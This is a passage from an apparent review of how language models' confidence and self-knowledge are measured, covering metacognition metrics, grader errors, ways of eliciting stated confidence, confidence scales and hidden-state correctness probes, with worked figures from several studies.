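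Studies of people give stronger evidence that task accuracy affects metacognition scores. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from two-choice experiments. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that the M-ratio depends somewhat on task performance. The M-ratio also becomes unstable when d' is close to 0, and in Rahnev's data the same person's M-ratio varied a lot from day to day, even with 400 trials each day. Rahnev still considers it a good default.

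With language models, higher accuracy might also lower AUROC. A weak model makes many blatant mistakes, which tend to come with low confidence and are easy to spot. A strong model's mistakes may be mainly near misses, which it had good reason to be confident about. Cacioli raised this possibility to explain why, in one version of the study, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence. If higher accuracy can either raise or lower AUROC, no simple rule can adjust one model's score to match another's.

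### Questions without two options

Many tests of self-knowledge ask open questions, such as who wrote a certain novel. Cacioli argues that meta-d' has no clear meaning there, because the model never chooses between two options. A researcher can still calculate it by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. But then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model. The remaining small differences reflect how widely the confidence scores for right and wrong answers are spread.

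Servajean and Servajean are more permissive. They write that researchers can apply meta-d' to open questions by relabelling the answers in this way, though some of its assumptions may then fail and some authors prefer to avoid it. They recommend it "whenever applicable". Rahnev restricts most of the 17 measures to two-choice tasks.

I find Cacioli's objection convincing for open questions. If both numbers come from the same table, their ratio can't show how much of the available evidence the model used. The objection doesn't apply to Servajean and Servajean's experiments, which used real two-way choices, or to experiments that use meta-d' to compare confidence scales on such tasks.

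As a replacement, Cacioli uses a measure from Dayan, normalised metacognitive information. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once we know the model's confidence:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H(correctness) is the entropy of correctness, which is 1 bit if the model is right half the time and 0 if it is always right. I(correctness; confidence) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the model's confidence reduces that entropy. Model A scores 0 on this measure and models B and C score 1.

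Dayan works through real data from a person judging the tilt of a pattern. The person was right in 855 of 998 trials, so the uncertainty (entropy) about whether a given answer was right is 0.593 bits. The uncertainty falls to 0.093 bits for high-confidence answers, of which 415 out of 420 were right, and rises to 0.793 bits for low-confidence answers, of which 440 out of 578 were right. The average of these two values, weighted by the number of trials, is about 0.499 bits. Knowing the person's confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, or about 16%.

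This calculation works for any question with a marked answer, but the score tends to rise when researchers divide confidence into more levels, so only studies with the same number of levels are comparable. The score also doesn't show whether the model is more confident when it is right or when it is wrong. A model that was always more confident in its wrong answers would have an AUROC of 0 but would score as well as one that was always more confident in its right answers. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often the model is right, but not for how hard its mistakes are to spot.

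Cacioli cites Fitousi (2025), *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, to support using Dayan's measure on tasks with more than two options. But Fitousi writes that the measure does not apply to such tasks and proposes a more general one. I don't think this undermines Cacioli's calculation, which needs only confidence and correctness, but the citation supports it less than it seems to.

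### One dataset, three conclusions

Cacioli's study has gone through three versions, all based on the same 224,000 answers. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures. The models were Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the questions came from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

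The first version used the M-ratio. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) cites that version's result as "fully inverted rankings". The second version, dated 15 July 2026, replaced the M-ratio with normalised information because the M-ratio was unsuited to open questions. It notes that this change reversed the direction of the main comparison between models. The M-ratios had almost exactly followed the spread of the confidence scores, a ranking in which Mistral came last. With normalised information, Mistral came first, with the most informative confidence (0.328) despite the lowest accuracy on TriviaQA (43%). Gemma had the least informative confidence (0.143) and the highest accuracy (60%).

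The third version, dated 30 July, corrected the grading. The original grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or very nearly. A comparison with human judgements showed that it had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that also accepts any answer containing a listed answer, and recalculated all the results.

| Finding | 15 July version | 30 July version |
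|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between accuracy and informative confidence | −1.00 on TriviaQA, with the same pattern reported on Natural Questions | −0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.00 on Natural Questions |
| Most informative model's score divided by the least informative model's | 2.3 | 1.98 |
| Model with the least informative confidence | Gemma | Gemma |
| Subject with the least informative confidence | Science for three models, geography for Gemma | Science for all four |
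| Rank correlation between informative confidence and the gain from dropping doubtful answers | +0.80 | +1.00 |

The claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence did not hold up, and Cacioli now attributes it largely to a grader that penalised the most wordy model. The correction lowered Mistral's scores by more than a third in each of the four subjects that both versions report, and barely changed the other models' scores. Mistral had scored above the Llama base model in all four subjects and now scores below it in each.

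Another claim, that confidence was most informative in arts and literature for every model, was wrong for a different reason. The table in the July 15 version omitted pop culture and sports, the subjects where confidence was most informative.

The finding about temperature mostly held up. Raising it lowered accuracy, but for three of the four models it hardly changed how informative confidence was. The result about dropping doubtful answers became stronger. When each model keeps only the half of its answers with the highest confidence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rises from 58.4% to 82.8% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%, so Llama overtakes Gemma.

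The change of metric made little difference. Normalised information and AUROC ranked the four models in the same order in both July versions, so AUROC would also have led to the wrong conclusion with the old grades and the corrected one with the new grades.

In the earlier *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which used three of the same models, people checked 1,200 of the grader's judgements and found that it had marked 30.1% of correct answers wrong. Most of these errors came from incomplete lists of accepted answers (57%) or long-winded replies (32%). Cacioli reasoned that the errors would lower all scores evenly and leave the order of conditions unchanged, because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument is fair for comparing temperatures, but not for comparing a wordy model with a terse one.

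The new figures also contain grading errors. People checked another 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of those the corrected grader still rejected were right. This error rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli advises against relying on small differences in the new rankings.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader that makes random mistakes does limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show what happens to AUROC if each mark has a probability p of being flipped:

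measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

The formula is exact when half the answers are right. If 10% of the answers are graded incorrectly, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Every confidence measure moves towards 0.5 in the same way, so with enough answers the best one still has the highest AUROC.

The faulty grader made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was. Random misses would have made it look less informative, so the misses seem to have fallen mainly on answers with low confidence. When the grader wrongly rejected one of these answers, Mistral's low confidence in it looked justified.

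Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is biased whenever a grader's errors are correlated with the confidence score. Their main example is answer length. One common confidence score is the product of all the token probabilities, each of which is below 1, so longer answers get lower scores. One common grader, ROUGE-L, measures the word overlap between the answer and a short reference, and it also gives longer answers lower scores. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes a full, correct sentence about Paris. The sentence's length lowers its confidence score and also causes the grader to reject it, so the confidence score appears to have detected a mistake.

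Santilli and colleagues evaluated eight ways of measuring uncertainty on four models and four datasets, using seven graders. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as the more sophisticated methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the graders that used a language model agreed with them best.

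A researcher who wanted a particular confidence measure to do well could choose a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the most favourable grader for each of 14 measures. Perplexity, which ranks a model's answers exactly as Cacioli's average log-probability does, was among the top three measures on 12.5% of datasets with a reference grader and on 44% with its most favourable grader. For P(True), the measure Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the share of datasets rose from 25% to 37.5%. Even answer length, used as a confidence measure, went from 31% to 56%.

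Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend grading answers with several language models and prompts, calculating the AUROC for each, and averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halves the random variation of a single grader. They also suggest tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to supply the confidence, because its errors could then affect both.

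Grading errors also affect calibration, as in the George Washington example. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes several real cases like it, and another in which the reference answer wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when the model had correctly said eight. Fixing such errors raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four percentage points and that of Claude Sonnet by three, and made both look much better calibrated.

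The format of a reply can cause the same problem. *Bigger or Cheaper?* notes that smaller models often ignored the requested format and replied "Beignets" instead of "Answer: beignets". Its grader accepts both, because a stricter one would have counted failures to follow instructions as failures to know the answer.

Checking a grader's overall accuracy may not be enough to validate a comparison, because its mistakes could favour one side. In a case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher under one condition than another when graded automatically. When people graded the same cases, the gap was 2.3 points, and the true difference could have been zero. A second difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, while a third hardly changed, going from −16.3 to −16.7.

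## Does the answer depend on how the model is asked for its confidence?

Even with a perfect grader, researchers have to get a confidence score from the model. They can read it from the model's probabilities, ask the model for it, or infer it from how consistently the model answers, and these methods often give different numbers for the same answer. In 2023, two teams tested some of the same chat models and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether the models could state their own confidence, although their results were more compatible than those conclusions suggest.

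### One question, several scores

Suppose a researcher asks a model which river flows through Baghdad. The correct answer is the Tigris. In this invented example, the model gives a probability of 50% to the reply "Tigris", 25% to "The Tigris", 20% to "Euphrates" and 5% to everything else. The researcher could end up with any of these confidence scores:

| Method | What the researcher does | Confidence in the Tigris |
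|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in "Tigris" | 50% |
| Agreement among samples | Asks ten times and counts the replies that mean the Tigris | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Stated number | Asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct | 90% |
| Stated number, several guesses | Asks for four guesses and a probability for each | 70% |
| Stated phrase | Offers phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and converts the chosen one to a number | 95% |

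Token probability measures confidence in one exact string. Here it understates the model's confidence in the Tigris, because the model splits its probability between two wordings. It can also be high for a false statement. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

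Agreement among samples counts different wordings of the same answer together. With enough samples at temperature 1, it would settle at 75%, the total probability of the two correct replies, so it estimates the model's own probabilities. This method takes more work than the others, because the researcher has to run the model many times and decide which replies mean the same thing. It also fails when a model has learned a falsehood so firmly that it gives the same wrong answer every time.

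A stated number doesn't have to match the model's probabilities and could instead reflect how people talk about confidence in the training data. The table's three requests for stated confidence resemble prompts that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues gave to chat models in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They converted confidence phrases into numbers using a survey in which 123 people on social media said what probability each phrase meant to them. They also tried assigning each phrase the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on other questions. P(True) falls between asking the model for a score and reading its token probabilities.

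### The 2023 disagreement

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions. They concluded that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

They couldn't read token probabilities from most of these models, because the companies did not make them available. Instead, they ran each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. In practice they compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. These are the ECEs for the two OpenAI models:

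| Model and method | Trivia | Science exams | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, stated number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, stated number, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

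Asking for one guess and a number helped a lot on trivia but only a little on the science questions, where asking for four guesses helped more. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Across all five models and three datasets, a single guess with a stated number was better calibrated than agreement in 12 of 15 cases, and the three exceptions all involved Claude models.

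Small changes to the procedure could matter as much as the choice of method. Asking GPT-3.5 for its probability in a second message, instead of in the same reply as its answer, raised its ECE on trivia from 0.068 to 0.131. Asking it to reason step by step first did not help.

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models on eight datasets, covering maths problems, dates, counting, sports, everyday reasoning, law and business ethics. Their basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Their average AUROCs were 0.551 and 0.627, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Xiong and colleagues concluded that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence.

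This is how the two studies differ:

| | Tian and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mostly factual recall | Mostly reasoning, some professional knowledge |
| Models in both studies | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B |
| Main comparison | Stated confidence against agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence against actual accuracy |
| GPT-3.5's ECE with one guess | 0.068 to 0.389 | 0.224 to 0.660 |
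| GPT-4's ECE with one guess | 0.024 to 0.350 | 0.085 to 0.310 |

The ranges for GPT-4 overlap almost completely. This comparison is rough, because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, which is not the usual definition. Still, their results show that stated confidence is badly calibrated on the questions about misconceptions. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than the alternative and still be far too high, so the two main findings are compatible.

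Xiong and colleagues also got better results with the prompt that asks for several guesses. On the five datasets where they tested it with GPT-3.5, the average ECE fell from 0.413 with the basic prompt to 0.178, and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.652. Part of the apparent conflict therefore came from the teams' different choices of default prompt.

On one of the reasoning tasks, GPT-4 behaved like the imaginary model A, which gave every answer the same confidence. When it reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064.

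The two studies do conflict over whether agreement among samples is better calibrated than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found it worse, while Xiong and colleagues found it better. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason step by step, using agreement among five samples instead of stated confidence lowered the average ECE from 0.250 to 0.187 and raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927.

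The type of question probably explains much of this. A model that reasons through a maths problem can go wrong in many places, so its wrong answers tend to differ from run to run while its right answers match. But if a model has learned a common misconception, it may repeat the same wrong answer each time. The results on factual questions fit this explanation. Tian and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and measured accuracy as they included less confident ones. GPT-3.5's scores for agreement and stated confidence were about the same on trivia (0.869 and 0.879) and science (0.752 and 0.744), but agreement did much worse on misconceptions (0.418, compared with 0.545 for stated confidence). Neither team tested the explanation directly by giving the same models both kinds of question.

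A researcher can also combine the two methods by weighting each sample by its stated confidence. Suppose a model answers "Tigris" four times with 90% confidence and "Euphrates" once with 60%. Simple agreement gives "Tigris" a score of 80%, and weighting raises it to 3.6 / 4.2, or about 86%. Xiong and colleagues found that weighting improved GPT-4's AUROC on five of six datasets but lowered it on GSM8K from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than guessing.

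Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has also tested what Tian and colleagues mostly couldn't, which is how stated confidence compares with real token probabilities. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten confidence measures on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. On average, token probability did better than stated confidence on both of these datasets:

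| Dataset and measure | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams), ECE | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SciQ (science exams), AUROC | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure), ECE | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure), AUROC | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Tian and colleagues also used science questions from SciQ, but found stated confidence better calibrated. They tested different models and estimated the probabilities from ten samples, so this is not a failed replication of their result. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, a study of when models should decline to answer, also found token probabilities better calibrated for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on PopQA. They could not make the comparison for GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which did not provide token probabilities. For many commercial models, stated confidence and agreement are still the only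 options.

### From 0 to 20, or from 0 to 100?

Most studies that ask models to rate their confidence numerically use only a scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the scale matters. They gave six models questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two from Meta's Llama 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

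On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those.

Dai and Wang then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50, and converted all the scores to a common range. They added an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to this part of the study. All seven models had their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.76 on the 0–100 scale and 0.70 on the 0–5 scale. The gain over 0–100 was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the temperature did not change either model's gain on MMLU.

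The clustering is easy to verify by counting replies, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain.

Dai and Wang split the confidence scores into high and low at different cut-offs, then used these splits to calculate both the numerator and the denominator of the M-ratio. Cacioli's objection to M-ratios for open questions therefore applies here too.

The cut-offs also affect the scales differently. With a cut-off of 0.9, only scores above 0.9 count as high, which means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 10 on the 0–10 scale. Llama 4 Maverick's most common score was 90, just too low to count as high. Some of the difference between scales could come from whether a model's most common scores are above the cut-off.

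Calibration also seems to improve, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the answers are binned. On MMLU, moving from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with the usual equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's improvement likewise shrank from 0.033 to 0.003. Dai and Wang present this as evidence that ECE is unreliable when scores cluster. It also means that most of the improvement measured with equal-width bins came from the binning.

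The accuracy figures are odd too. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right, while Xiong and colleagues had recorded 93.6% for GPT-4 three years earlier. If a formatting or grading problem caused the low figure, the models were less overconfident than they appear. Correcting the problem wouldn't change how often Gemini's stated confidence was 100, but it could raise the 79%.

Unusual scales give clearer evidence that models don't fully adjust to the range they are given. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's scores and 21.2% of the smaller Qwen3 model's were well outside that range. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' scores still stayed near the top. A model that always answered 90 would express 90% of full confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 but only 75% on this one, even if its underlying confidence were the same.

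Dai and Wang also looked at the token probabilities of the confidence numbers for the two open models they examined. On the 0–100 scale, more than 90% of the probability they measured was on multiples of five, compared with under 70% on the 0–20 scale. They suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in the training data.

### Does rewording the request change the score?

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) studied how well models decide when to search the web. A 2026 revision added a test of whether stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, and the results seem at first to contradict the finding about scales. One wording asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany its answer with a confidence score on the same scale. On 100 questions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 with web search and 0.85 without it for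 GPT-5, and at 0.86 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kale used the same scale in both wordings, so this result isn't evidence against an effect of scale. Even if the scales had differed, a high correlation could have hidden a real effect. Suppose a model scores three answers 95, 95 and 80 on a 0–100 scale, and 19, 18 and 16 on a 0–20 scale. The second set converts to 95, 90 and 80, and its correlation with the first is 0.94. If only the first answer is right, the AUROC is 0.75 on the 0–100 scale, because the first two answers tie, and 1.0 on the 0–20 scale.

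A correlation also ignores constant differences. If one wording lowered every score by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect, but calibration could be very different. To show that two ways of asking are interchangeable, a researcher would have to compare the ECE and AUROC under each, as well as the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Dai and Wang varied both the wording and the scale, but only for GPT-5.2 on MMLU. They told the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, or swapped the ends of the scale so that the lowest number meant certainty. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage of 0.03 in both cases. But swapping the ends lowered the M-ratio by 0.03 on both scales, so for this model the wording mattered as much as the scale. It is still unclear whether the advantage of the 0–20 scale would hold under a better measure of discrimination, or for other models when the wording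 changes.

Xia and colleagues ran a larger test of rewording, using ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much the confidence score varied among the versions that led to the same answer. Stated confidence hardly varied, with an average standard deviation of about 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA. Token probability varied more, with standard deviations of about 0.06 and 0.05.

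That steadiness isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always gives a confidence of 95 will do so however the question is phrased. Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes when the answer does. For each question, they drew ten answers from the model, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the model's confidence in the largest and smallest groups. Their sensitivity score is how much more confidence differs between these two groups than within the largest one.

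Stated confidence scored only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, while P(True) scored 0.18 and 0.25. On SciQ, switching to a different answer changed a model's stated confidence by only about three percentage points more than rephrasing the same answer did. A score this low suggests that the stated number depends more on the question than on the answer. A perfect score isn't always the right target, though, because some answers with different meanings should get similar confidence, for example if both are wrong.

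The usual metrics can miss this problem. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence score that was based only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity to the answer was zero. Someone looking only at the first two numbers might conclude that the model could judge its own answers.

Rewording is also a fairly gentle change. Zong and colleagues changed the stakes by telling the model that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for saying "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also listed principles such as always telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

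With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's ECE on PopQA was 0.104, compared with 0.172 for ordinary stated confidence. The model chose to answer 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. If it had instead answered the 56% with the highest ordinary stated confidence, it would have got 32.3% of them wrong. The prompt made the model's stated confidence better calibrated but didn't make the model better at choosing which questions to answer. It did improve that choice for the other two models in the study.

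### Where the high numbers come from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of the inflated numbers inside two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the model favoured high numbers, the researchers compared the scores its output layer gave to six high numbers, such as 90, with those for six low ones, such as 10.

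The researchers took questions that a model had confidently got wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation the same. In some cases, this made the model much less confident. For these cases, they compared the model's internal activity with each answer to find the connections that pushed its confidence up. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the model's bias towards high confidence numbers by 74% to 79%. These connections mostly involved the middle and later layers, and largely the same components mattered on different datasets.

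The components responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right. This fits the low sensitivity that Xia and colleagues found in stated confidence.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted just ten components in each model as it wrote its confidence. On PopQA, this lowered the Qwen model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Llama model's from 0.570 to 0.020. On MMLU, ECE fell by less, about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

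These figures come from the adjustment strengths that worked best, and a lower ECE doesn't mean that the models became better at spotting their mistakes. Strengthening the adjustment for the Llama model lowered its ECE on PopQA from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Average confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, but the individual scores had probably become less informative.

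The study covers small models, and larger ones may produce their confidence numbers differently, although a similar adjustment also worked on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. If a few components raise stated confidence whatever the answer is, an inflated number is weak evidence that a model has no information about whether it is right. Its hidden states could contain that information without affecting the number it writes.

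## Do a model's hidden states show whether its answer is right?

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs in a model's hidden states that its answer is right. Some probes separate right answers from wrong ones very well, while others do little better than guessing, even on the same model. Much of the difference comes from which kinds of model mistakes the test includes. Researchers also disagree about whether a successful probe detects something about the particular model or only how hard a question is for any model.

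### Training a correctness probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, including trivia, maths problems and film reviews. The models answered in their own words. The researchers dropped refusals and marked the other answers right or wrong, usually by checking whether they contained the reference answer. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the mark from the hidden state at one layer and one token of the answer, and measured its AUROC on new questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

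The classifier was a logistic regression:

P(right) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h values are the numbers in the hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 of them at each layer. Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights w and the constant b so the predictions match the marks as closely as possible. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

How well a probe detects a model's mistakes depends a lot on which token's hidden state it reads. Suppose a model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier researchers usually read the hidden state at the end of the reply or the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness was usually strongest at the answer itself, "Hartford". On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85.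 A researcher who tried only the last token would have concluded that the model's hidden states contained much less information about its mistakes.

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, an influential early example, was tested on statements that models read rather than on answers they gave. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network that took as input the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B, as they processed true and false statements from a dataset. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising facts about one topic. Success on this test means that a model's hidden states differ between true and false sentences that it reads. That falls well short of showing that the model "knows when it's lying", as the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper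 claims.

Even that result may be fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilt the same kind of probe and tested it on altered versions of the original statements. According to its subtitle, the representations such probes detect "rely on superficial resemblance".

### What probes can detect

The table compares Orgad and colleagues' probe with a much simpler measure, the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its answer. All the figures are AUROCs.

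| Model | Lowest token probability, trivia | Probe, trivia | Lowest token probability, maths | Probe, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The probe outperformed token probabilities on maths for every model, but on trivia only for the instruction-tuned models. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' warning that chat training can distort token probabilities. In Mistral, that training seems to have left information about whether trivia answers were right in the hidden states but partly removed it from the probabilities.

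Orgad and colleagues also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick the answer most likely to be right. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. On questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one, accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer internally and still keep giving a wrong one.

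Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar gap by trying to decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers of models that were about to output something else. They used three decoding methods because reasonable methods disagree about which facts count as available. In a substantial fraction of failures, all three found the correct token. Strengthening the model's support for that token just before it answered usually made the model start its answer with it, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Decoding part of an answer from a model therefore doesn't show that the model can produce the whole answer.

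### A probe trained on one task may fail on another

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth because they counted a reversed signal as a success. An AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5. Token probabilities, which need no training, did about as well in most cases.

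Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as answering factual questions about trivia and film roles, or different tests of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one. This is compatible with Azaria and Mitchell's tests on new topics, because changing the topic of a true-or-false statement is a much smaller change than switching from trivia to sentiment analysis.

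Some kinds of mistake were also harder to recognise than others. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the 30 answers the model gave to each, then trained probes to recognise each group. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions where the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

### Mistakes that resemble knowledge

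Cheang and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because a model can reach a wrong answer by the same internal process it uses to recall a fact. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. That association could lead a model to say correctly that he worked in Chicago, or incorrectly that he was born there. A model that has learned nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston might also give a wrong birthplace, such as Portland, but it would be guessing a plausible city.

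They call a mistake associated if it depends on something the model learned about the subject, and unassociated if it doesn't. To tell the two apart, they wrote 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They gave these to the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and marked the answers. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name.

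Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when processing later ones. With it blocked, the model has to continue the sentence without drawing on the name. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities before and after blocking, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set is from another. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing. In an invented example, blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 20%, and the rest goes to one other token. The divergence is about 0.28 bits. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002 bits.

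The researchers used the average divergence of the right answers as their threshold. They classed a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above this threshold and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

They then trained separate detectors to tell right answers from each type of error, using 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

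| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Across all the detectors, scores range from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors and from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Without the last two detectors, which don't use the model's internal states, the ranges are 0.91 to 0.93 and 0.58 to 0.69. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with the last-token probe scoring 0.92 and 0.63.

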